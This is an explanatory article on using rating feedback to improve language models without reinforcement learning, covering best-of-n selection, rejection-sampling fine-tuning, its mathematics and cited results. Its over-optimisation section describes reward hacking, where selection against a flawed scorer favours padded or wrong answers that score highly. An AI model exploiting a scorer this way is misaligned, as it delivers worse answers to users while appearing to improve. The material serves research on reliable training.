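# Training language models on feedback without reinforcement learning: selected samples, rewritten answers and feedback memory

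## What feedback is, and what reinforcement learning does with it

Developers improve language models partly by having people, or automatic judges in their place, rate the models' answers. The best-known way to use this feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. In RLHF, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then trains to score highly on those predictions. RLHF is expensive and fiddly to run, and several simpler methods use the same feedback differently. One fine-tunes the model on its own highest-scoring answers. Another has a model rewrite weak answers using written comments, and trains on the rewrites. A third leaves the model's weights unchanged, stores the feedback, and adds the relevant pieces to the prompt when a similar request comes in.

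### The model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and an answer is its action. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is much simpler than the usual reinforcement learning problem. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, whereas an answer normally ends the episode and receives a single reward as a whole.

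Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest way to change a policy. It takes prompts paired with answers and adjusts the weights so that those answers become more probable, by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is the one that developers already use in pretraining, except that they leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions.

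This formula does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) complained that the loss treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error, and that it pulls the model towards poor demonstrations as well as good ones. The quality of SFT therefore depends heavily on the answers in the training data, which feedback can help improve.

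### A running task: 48 tokens for a forum post

Stiennon and colleagues worked on a task small enough to follow by hand, in which the policy reads a Reddit post and writes a summary of at most 48 tokens, roughly 35 words. Their dataset, TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), contains 123,169 posts after filtering, each with a summary by its writer. A summary is better the more faithfully it conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still uses the task, training a model of 2.8 billion parameters with the output capped at 50 tokens and GPT-4 as the judge.

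One of the posts comes from a man of twenty who is about to go on his first ever date. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, the weather is too poor for swimming, he is nervous, and he wants tips. A model with SFT alone produced a summary that mentions the girl, the beach and the request for advice but omits both the bicycles and the fact that this is his first date. The summary from the model trained with RLHF has both. (It also spends a token or two on "Thanks!")

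### What a piece of feedback carries

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines feedback as a function that takes a prompt and one or more answers and returns a judgement. The judgement can take several forms, and the examples below show how each might look for the weaker beach summary.

| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 out of 7 | What is wrong, and whether another rater's 4 means the same |
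| Comparison | Worse than the other summary | How much worse, why, and whether either is any good |
| Correct-or-incorrect verdict | Passes: within 48 tokens | Everything the check does not cover, here faithfulness |
| Written comment | "Leaves out that this is his first date" | How good the summary is overall |

Comparisons became the standard form of feedback in RLHF because they are easy to collect and don't require raters to share a scale, but they are still noisy. On a subset of Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

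They also carry little information, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) argues for written feedback on those grounds. For each Reddit post in its dataset, a model wrote three summaries. An annotator compared two of them, commented on the most important shortcoming of the third, and then wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. Because the same person gave all three kinds of feedback on the same post, the dataset is unusually good for comparing how useful each kind is.

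*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, tried to measure how much more information a comment carries than a comparison. It used a public dataset in which several annotators had given preferences, scores and comments on the same answers. A preference alone supplied most of the information needed to recover the majority's verdict, and scores and comments added only a little. That result deserves some suspicion, because the majority's verdict is itself a preference that partly consists of the vote used to predict it, and because the comments entered the analysis only as the output of a small text-embedding model fed to a simple classifier. Comments were much more useful for predicting how strongly an annotator preferred one answer. They carried about 0.9 bits of information about this beyond what was known from which answer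 the annotator preferred, and almost none when they were shuffled at random. The survey interprets these results to mean that comparisons are enough to improve a model generally and that comments help when the aim is to fix something in particular. This seems plausible, though measuring information this way can't show what a model would learn from either.

### RLHF, step by step

RLHF on the summarising task starts from a policy already trained with SFT on the human-written summaries. This starting point is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

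Stiennon and colleagues first collected comparisons. For each post, they sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the starting policy and the original human summaries, and asked labellers to pick the better of two. They released 64,832 of these comparisons.

Next, a reward model learns to predict the picks. It is a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, for a post and a summary. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between pairs, turns two such numbers into a probability that people prefer the first summary:

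$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring summary's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the summary the labeller chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human summaries.

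The last step trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it began. Lambert gives the objective in a form equivalent to this:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

$D$ is the collection of prompts. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the new policy's answers, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a summary has become twenty times as probable as it was under the original policy, its log ratio is $\log 20$, about 3 nats, and the penalty lowers its reward by about $3\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty.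 It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, because the reliability of its scores on other summaries is unknown.

To climb this objective they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of a family of algorithms that take policy-gradient steps. The policy writes a batch of summaries, the reward model scores them, and an additional network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward was to be expected. The gap between what came and what was expected is the advantage, $A_t$. The update then follows

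$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. (Compare SFT, which only ever pushes the given answers up.) PPO's own contribution is a brake. It tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and maximises

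$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

The gradient for a token with a positive advantage drops to zero once the token has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as before. For a token with a negative advantage, this happens once it has become less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as probable. This method requires four large models at once: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value function.

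Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model about ten times its size. The RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters length accounted for about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT.

### GRPO, and rewards from a verifier

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics models, does away with the value function. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and lets the group supply the expectation:

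$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage, and the rest of the method resembles PPO, including the clipping. Suppose a group of four has one correct answer with reward 1 and three wrong ones with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt affects the update only through the KL penalty.

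Rewards of 0 and 1 usually come from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. In the version of GRPO described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. Lambert distinguishes this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from RLHF. A reward model approximates human taste from a limited sample of it, so a policy can raise its score while true quality falls. A verifier checks correctness directly, but if its checks are incomplete it can still reward wrong answers, as when a unit test misses a bug. For the beach summary, a verifier could check little beyond the token count. PPO and GRPO can each use either kind of reward. Here, "scorer" means anything that rates an answer, whether a reward model, a verifier or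 a language model acting as judge.

### Where reinforcement learning stops

"Without reinforcement learning" means here that training includes no policy-gradient step, in which an algorithm computes advantages and uses them to weight the update. The weights either change through SFT or stay fixed. These methods may still use a reward model, human comparisons or both.

Researchers disagree about which methods count as reinforcement learning. Lambert lists rejection sampling, which filters a model's answers with a reward model and fine-tunes on the survivors, as "the most basic RLHF technique". Fernandes and colleagues classify training on approved answers as imitation learning, separate from reinforcement learning. Lambert's view has some mathematical support, because repeatedly training a model on its own successes can be written as a simple policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a success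 and 0 for anything else. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also has no reinforcement learning loop. The distinction still matters to anyone deciding what to build, because without that loop a team can train a model using a way to sample answers, some feedback on them and an ordinary fine-tuning script.

### Three places for feedback to act

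Take the weaker beach summary again, the one without the bicycles or the first date.

Developers can use feedback to choose the training answers. The policy writes, say, sixteen summaries of the post, a scorer rates them, and the highest-rated one is added to the SFT dataset. The scores affect the weights only through that choice, so if none of the sixteen summaries mentions the bicycles, scoring them more carefully won't teach the policy to mention them.

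It can also rewrite them. A labeller comments that the summary omits the first date, and a model uses the post, the summary and the comment to write a new version, called a refinement. The dataset then pairs the refinement with the post alone, so that the policy learns to write the better summary on its first attempt. This is the idea behind Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), the method of Scheurer and colleagues. It can produce summaries that the policy would rarely have sampled unaided, provided the rewriting model can act on the comment.

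Feedback can also change the prompt at inference, when the model answers users with its weights fixed. The labeller's comment goes into a store, perhaps as a general rule such as "When someone asks for advice, say what is unusual about their situation." The next time a user submits a post asking for advice, a search finds the rule and a program adds it to the prompt. The correction takes effect within minutes, and deleting the entry undoes it. But the rule helps only when the search finds it and the model follows it.

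## Scoring several answers and picking the best

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-n sampling, which needs no training. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest rating. If a policy mentions the first date in only one beach summary out of ten, the chance that at least one of sixteen summaries mentions it is 81%. A scorer that gives the detail a high rating will then pick a summary that includes it. However, the policy must generate sixteen summaries for every one delivered. Fine-tuning on the best-scored answers starts with the same selection step, so a scorer's mistakes can end up in the model's weights too.

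### Choosing a scorer

A verifier is the best choice when a program can check what matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested scorers mostly by giving them four answers to a prompt, only one of them right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the prompt included an exact instruction, such as answering without the letter "u", the reward model with the best overall result picked the answer that followed the instruction only 66% of the time. A short program can check such an instruction perfectly, and Malik and colleagues used such programs to label the answers. A verifier can't rank the answers that pass, so it often makes sense to discard the failures with a verifier and rank the rest with another scorer.

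For a task like the beach summary, the choice is between a reward model and a language-model judge. A reward model is quick and gives finely graded scores, but changing its criteria means retraining it on new comparisons. A judge takes its criteria from a prompt that anyone can edit, but it usually has to generate text for each rating, and its ratings tend to be coarse. In Malik and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the company Skywork beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, at spotting answers that drifted off the question (98% against 81%) and at safety (97% against 88%). Gemini was better at mathematics (90% against 78%). Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed these gaps, but the results are a good reason to judge a scorer by its record on similar tasks rather than by its average.

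A benchmark can help narrow down which reward models to try. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among sixteen answers to prompts from seven other tests, and a model's RewardBench 2 average correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. The models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among the top few. The same averages were a poor guide to results with PPO, where reward models with high scores often did badly if they were built on a different base model from the policy. Part of the reason is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while a policy gradient also depends on their sizes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but not always for RLHF.

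Reward model benchmarks are much less useful when the preferences are personal. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models on three benchmarks of individual users' preferences and compared each ranking with one based on best-of-n results. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.09 for two benchmarks and 0.26 for the third.

### Testing the top pick

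A scorer that orders most pairs correctly can still be bad at finding the best answer. If it orders each pair correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rank the best of sixteen answers above the other fifteen only 21% of the time. For this reason, *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that covers diverse preferences, reports best-of-n accuracy as well as pairwise accuracy. Under best-of-n accuracy, the scorer fails an item if it ranks even one wrong answer above the right one. This can be too strict for summaries, since the second-best may be nearly as good as the best.

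Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses a measure that allows for near misses:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the scorer's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}.$$

A recovery of 0% means the scorer does no better than chance, and 100% means it always picks the best answer. Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data, but recovery was only 21%.

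Differences between prompts accounted for most of the variation in both sets of scores (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference). Some prompts had only poor answers, and agreement about those prompts raises the correlation but doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about twenty distinct ratings, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. The reference scores are only a stand-in for quality, but GPT-5.2, a better judge, did much better against similar reference scores, reaching 69% recovery on a sample of 500 prompts.

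Asking a judge which of two answers is better removes most of the ties. On pairs of answers, this raised GPT-5's recovery from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer and were very easy. When Landesberg compared every pair in sets of four and accounted for the tokens used, plain ratings did better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a routine for pairwise scorers that needs fewer comparisons. It shuffles the answers, compares the first two, and then compares the winner with the next answer until none remain. This takes 15 comparisons for sixteen answers, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the best answer.

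The answers used in the test matter as much as the measure. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at separating the good answers. Test answers should therefore come from the policy that will be used, sampled in the same way. In a trial of 24 prompts where all four answers came from one model, recovery was 2% despite a correlation of 0.70. The trial was too small to trust the exact figure, but a scorer has to distinguish between samples from one model, which are often much alike.

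The most useful test is a plot of quality against $n$, the number of answers the scorer picks from. It starts with 64 scored answers to each of a few hundred prompts. People, or a stronger scorer, then rate the scorer's top pick from the first 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers, without knowing which $n$ each pick came from. If the line is flat, the scorer's picks are no better than a single sampled answer. If it rises and then falls, the peak is the largest $n$ worth using.

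When the stronger scorer is cheap enough to rate all $N$ answers, there is no need to rely on one arbitrary subset. Sort the answers from the lowest score to the highest, and let $q_i$ be the trusted quality of the answer in position $i$. The average quality of best-of-n over every possible subset is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, q_i,$$

because answer $i$ is the top pick exactly when the other $n-1$ answers come from the $i-1$ below it. The stronger scorer must not share the first one's biases. If both like long answers, the line will keep rising while real quality falls.

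A reward model used to select training data may also need a test of whether its scores are comparable across prompts. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, but keeping the best 30% of a whole pool also means comparing answers to different prompts. Bradley-Terry training does nothing to put scores for different prompts on a common scale. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that the reward model that most accurately ranked answers to the same prompt selected a worse training set than one also trained to match each prompt's average rating.

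### What best-of-n does to the policy

Best-of-n changes which answers users see in a way that is simple enough to write down. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model, and let $Q(y)$ be the share of its answers to a prompt that score lower than $y$. Suppose for now that no two answers tie. Best-of-n returns $y$ when one of the $n$ draws is $y$ and the other $n-1$ all score lower. Any of the $n$ draws can be the winning one, so, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write it, the density is

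$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,Q(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y \mid x).$$

With $n = 16$, an answer at the top of the range becomes 16 times as likely as before, and an answer in the middle, with $Q = 0.5$, becomes 2,048 times less likely. No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely, so best-of-n will still rarely produce an answer that the base model almost never writes.

The win rate over one sample from the base model follows by symmetry. Draw $n+1$ answers and set one aside as the opponent. Each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the highest-scoring, so the opponent wins with probability $1/(n+1)$ and best-of-n wins with probability

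$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

For the KL divergence, note that $Q$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for answers from the base model, so for the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of the log ratio $\ln(n u^{n-1})$ under that density:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \; du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The integral equals $-1/n$, which gives the last step.

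| $n$ | Win rate over one base sample | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 nats |

Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the cost and adds about four percentage points.

The scorer that picks the answers also determines these win rates, so they don't measure quality. A scorer that assigned every answer a random number would also reach 94.1% at $n = 16$ by its own ratings. The figure is still a useful ceiling to compare with human judges' results. If people prefer the best of sixteen to a single sample only 60% of the time, most of what the scorer selects for isn't what they want.

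The KL formula is exact only when scores are continuous, so that no single answer has positive probability and no two draws tie. For real answers, which are discrete, it is an upper bound. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact probability of returning $y$ when scores are distinct as $F(y)^n - Q(y)^n$, where $Q(y)$ is the probability that a single draw scores below $y$ and $F(y) = Q(y) + \pi_0(y)$. Gui and colleagues point out that any answer of appreciable length has a tiny probability, so the true divergence is usually very close to the bound.

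Ties can make the gap much larger. Suppose a verifier scores each answer 1 or 0, the policy is right a quarter of the time, and ties are broken at random. Best-of-16 is then right 99% of the time, and its divergence from the base model is 1.32 nats rather than 1.84. The divergence never exceeds $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, however large $n$ becomes, because best-of-$n$ can do no more than return one of the policy's correct answers every time.

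### Why it is hard to beat at the same divergence

Gui and colleagues asked which policy has the highest win rate among all those at a given KL divergence from the base model. The win rate is just the average of $Q$ over the new policy's answers, so the problem has the same form as the RLHF objective, with $Q$ in place of the reward. Its solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{c\,Q(y)},$$

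where the constant $c$ sets how far the policy moves. Best-of-n multiplies the base probabilities by $nQ^{n-1}$ instead, but the two curves turn out to have almost the same effect. At the 0.64 nats that best-of-4 uses, the optimal policy would win 80.4% of the time, against 80.0% for best-of-4. The largest difference is at $n = 2$, where the optimum is 67.6% and best-of-2 gets 66.7%. No training algorithm could therefore do noticeably better by this measure at the same divergence.

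This result is strong but fairly narrow. It assumes the scorer is correct, and it counts wins but ignores their size, whereas RLHF maximises the average reward and may accept many small losses for a few large gains. KL divergence is also only a rough measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length between trained models that their KL estimates did not reflect.

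Best-of-n also can't move far from the base model without an impractical number of samples. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so moving 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per answer. A trained policy can move that far and still generate only one sample per answer, which is one reason to train a model to imitate best-of-n.

### Over-optimisation

A flawed scorer does more damage as $n$ grows. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of beach summary, and the scorer overrates long ones. Ordinary summaries make up 89%, and people and the scorer both give them 4 out of 7. Another 10% mention the bicycles and the first date, and both give these 6. The last 1% invent a detail to fill all 48 tokens. People give these 2, but the scorer gives them 7.

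| $n$ | Average score of the pick | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.23 | 4.18 |
| 4 | 4.78 | 4.59 |
| 16 | 5.84 | 5.10 |
| 64 | 6.47 | 4.10 |
| 256 | 6.92 | 2.31 |

Up to about sixteen samples, drawing more mainly raises the chance of finding a good summary. Beyond that, it mainly raises the chance of drawing a padded one, and at $n = 64$ users would be better off with a single unselected sample. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A pairwise test wouldn't reveal much either, because this scorer orders 90% of pairs correctly when the two summaries are of different kinds. Its few mistakes all involve the highest-scoring summaries, which are the ones best-of-n selects.

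Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences, and selected answers with those. As $n$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the selecting model's score kept rising. Using a gold model makes it practical to check every value of $n$, but this method measures disagreement between two reward models and doesn't directly measure what people would think.

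Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated the design with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. They also offer a theorem that, as $n$ increases, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. The theorem is too strong as stated. A counterexample adds to the beach example an excellent summary that occurs once in a million samples, which people rate 7 and the scorer ranks first. Quality then falls towards 2 as before, but climbs back towards 7 after millions of samples. The theorem holds when quality rises and falls at most once as the score increases, and at values of $n$ that are practical to run, it is reasonable to look for a single peak.

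Khalaf and colleagues find the peak from one batch of answers that both the ordinary scorer and a trusted one have rated. Let $q(u)$ be the trusted quality of answers at percentile $u$ of the ordinary score. The average quality of best-of-n is $\int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$, and it peaks where its derivative with respect to $n$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\, du = 0.$$

They solve this numerically for $n$. They also test a softer selection rule, which returns answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. A large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n and a $\lambda$ near zero gives a random pick, so a developer can generate many answers without always taking the highest-scoring one. If the scorer is wrong at every level, neither method helps, and the best setting is not to select at all.

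Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured over-optimisation by checking whether answers were correct, without using a gold reward model. They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a general reward model to pick one. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On harder and more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. For one problem, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was a long, orderly and wrong calculation of how much laundry two people do. For another, a short and correct answer ranked 976th.

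All three reward models that Yu and colleagues tried on GSM8K got worse at large $n$. This is weak evidence about the best scorers, because even the model they used most, the strongest of the three, was fairly small. They also used a general reward model on problems where a verifier would have worked. But their results show how badly selection can fail when a scorer rates answers unlike its training data.

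### Making the scorer pessimistic

One remedy is to lower the score of any answer that the reward model is likely to be wrong about. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network is less accurate on unusual answers, so they subtract its error, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the reward. With this combined score, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at $n = 512$. On the varied reasoning tasks, selecting by the penalty alone did better (22.1% at $n = 512$) than combining it with the reward (11.0%), which suggests that the reward model made selection worse there. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. The long laundry answer also lacked the required final line, and the network was trained on answers that usually had one.

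Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model. They start with an ordinary reward model $r$ and fine-tune it to minimise

$$\big[\text{average } r \text{ of its own best-of-}n \text{ picks}\big] - \big[\text{average } r \text{ of reference answers}\big] + \beta\, L(r).$$

$L(r)$ is the usual loss on the human comparisons, and the reference answers come from an SFT model. At each step, the current reward model picks the best of $n$ new answers, and the update lowers the scores of those picks relative to the reference answers. If a pick scored highly because of an error in the reward model, its score falls easily because no human comparison supports it. It is harder to lower the score of a pick that resembles answers people preferred, since doing so increases $L(r)$.

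Tests of the method used the TL;DR summarising task, with 1-billion-parameter models as the policy and the reward model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each chosen summary against the one a person had written.

| $n$ | Win rate, ordinary reward model | Win rate, pessimistic reward model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% | 9.8 |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% | 4.6 |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% | 7.2 |
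| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% | 2.6 |

The pessimistic model won at every $n$, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6 because the ordinary reward model improved while the pessimistic model stayed roughly level. This isn't the pattern one would expect if the pessimistic model's main benefit were to prevent over-optimisation. The experiment shows that it chose better summaries from a small number of samples. Fluctuations in its scores suggest that differences of two or three points may be noise, and the results come from one task and one automatic judge.

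Xu and colleagues got a much clearer result when they optimized the policy harder, using PPO with no KL penalty. Training on the ordinary reward model moved the policy 193 nats from the reference model, and its win rate fell to 7.2%. Training on the pessimistic reward model moved it 114 nats, and its win rate reached 40.8%. Best-of-128 moves a policy at most 3.9 nats from the model it samples, which may be why the ordinary reward model had not begun to fail there.

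## Fine-tuning on the best-scored answers

Best-of-16 sampling costs sixteen answers every time a user asks for one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning pays for the extra samples during training instead, by running SFT on the best-scored answers so that a single sample is more likely to be good. The steps are:

1. Choose the prompts.
2. Sample several answers to each from the current policy.
3. Score every answer.
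4. Select the answers to keep.
5. Remove duplicates.
6. Run SFT on what remains.
7. Evaluate the new policy on prompts that played no part in training.
8. If it improved, sample from it and go round again.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) points out that sampling, scoring and training can run separately, with one model loaded at a time instead of the four that PPO needs. Anyone with the hardware to run SFT on a model can therefore use this method on it.

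### What the name means

Statisticians use rejection sampling to draw from a distribution $q$ that they can't sample directly. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, set out how it relates to the language-model version. The statistician draws $y$ from an easier distribution $\pi$ and accepts it with probability

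$$\frac{q(y)}{M\,\pi(y)},$$

where the constant $M$ is large enough that this never exceeds 1. The accepted draws then follow $q$ exactly.

Keeping every answer that passes a verifier fits this definition. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ answers a prompt correctly. Let $q$ be the policy's distribution restricted to correct answers, so $q(y) = \pi(y)/p$ if $y$ is correct and $0$ otherwise. With $M = 1/p$, the acceptance probability is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

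In statistics, rejection sampling means accepting or rejecting each sample independently. To sample from the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, a statistician would accept each answer with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer one point below the maximum would be accepted 14% of the time. Keeping the answer that a reward model scores highest doesn't fit this definition, because whether an answer is kept depends on which others were sampled with it. Language-model researchers use the name for both procedures, and sometimes for best-of-n sampling with no training.

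The training method has several names, most of which refer to small variations. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) compare several of these variations with their own, ReST-EM.

| Name | Answers kept | Rounds | Model that each round fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) | The highest-scoring answer to each prompt | Many, each on a batch of prompts | The latest one |
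| RFT (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) | Correct answers | One | The starting model |
| ReST (reinforced self-training) | Answers above a threshold, which rises over several passes through the same samples | Several | The latest one |
| ReST-EM | Up to ten correct answers per problem | Several | The base model |
| STaR (self-taught reasoner) | One answer per problem, if correct | Several | The base model |

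The term "expert iteration" comes from a 2017 method that used tree search to find better actions than the policy would choose alone, then trained the policy to imitate them. With language models, it usually means repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where drawing many samples replaces the search.

When the model gets a problem wrong, STaR also shows it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that this produced many more solutions with a correct final answer but faulty reasoning. Yao and colleagues had the same problem.

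### Choosing prompts and drawing samples

The easiest source of prompts is the dataset from the earlier SFT stage, though Lambert warns that reusing all of it can cause overfitting. The method doesn't need a huge number of prompts. Singh and colleagues got significant gains from 1,000 questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. Their results were slightly worse with 4,000 questions than with 2,000, which they put down to variation between training runs. The largest gains came on problems that the base model already solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

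The number of samples per prompt determines which prompts can contribute. To have a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, the policy needs 22 samples on a problem it solves 10% of the time and about 230 on one it solves 1% of the time. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as the usual range, and Singh and colleagues used 32 for mathematics and 64 for programming.

When a reward model picks the best of several sampled answers, drawing more samples raises the best score, but by less and less. Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Its average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with 8 samples per prompt, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. These scores come from the reward model that selected the training data, so they don't establish that the answers improved. When people compared answers to 100 prompts, they preferred the 32-sample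 model 40 times and the 8-sample model 24 times, with 36 ties. This suggests that the extra samples helped, but 100 prompts is a small sample. Going from 8 samples to 32 only increased training time from about five hours to seven.

Temperature controls how varied the samples are. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one of two possible tokens has a 10% chance at $T = 1$, its chance is 4% at $T = 0.7$ and 16% at $T = 1.3$. Raising the temperature gives the scorer a wider range of answers to choose from, but more of them are nonsense.

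In Dong and colleagues' tests with 8 samples, the starting model's best answers scored much higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1.0 (3.41 against 2.48). After training, the two models scored almost the same (2.20 and 2.14), and the one trained on answers sampled at 1.0 wrote more varied text. They advise using the highest temperature at which the selected answers still read well, and taking more samples to make up for the lower scores. Finding that temperature requires reading some of the selected answers.

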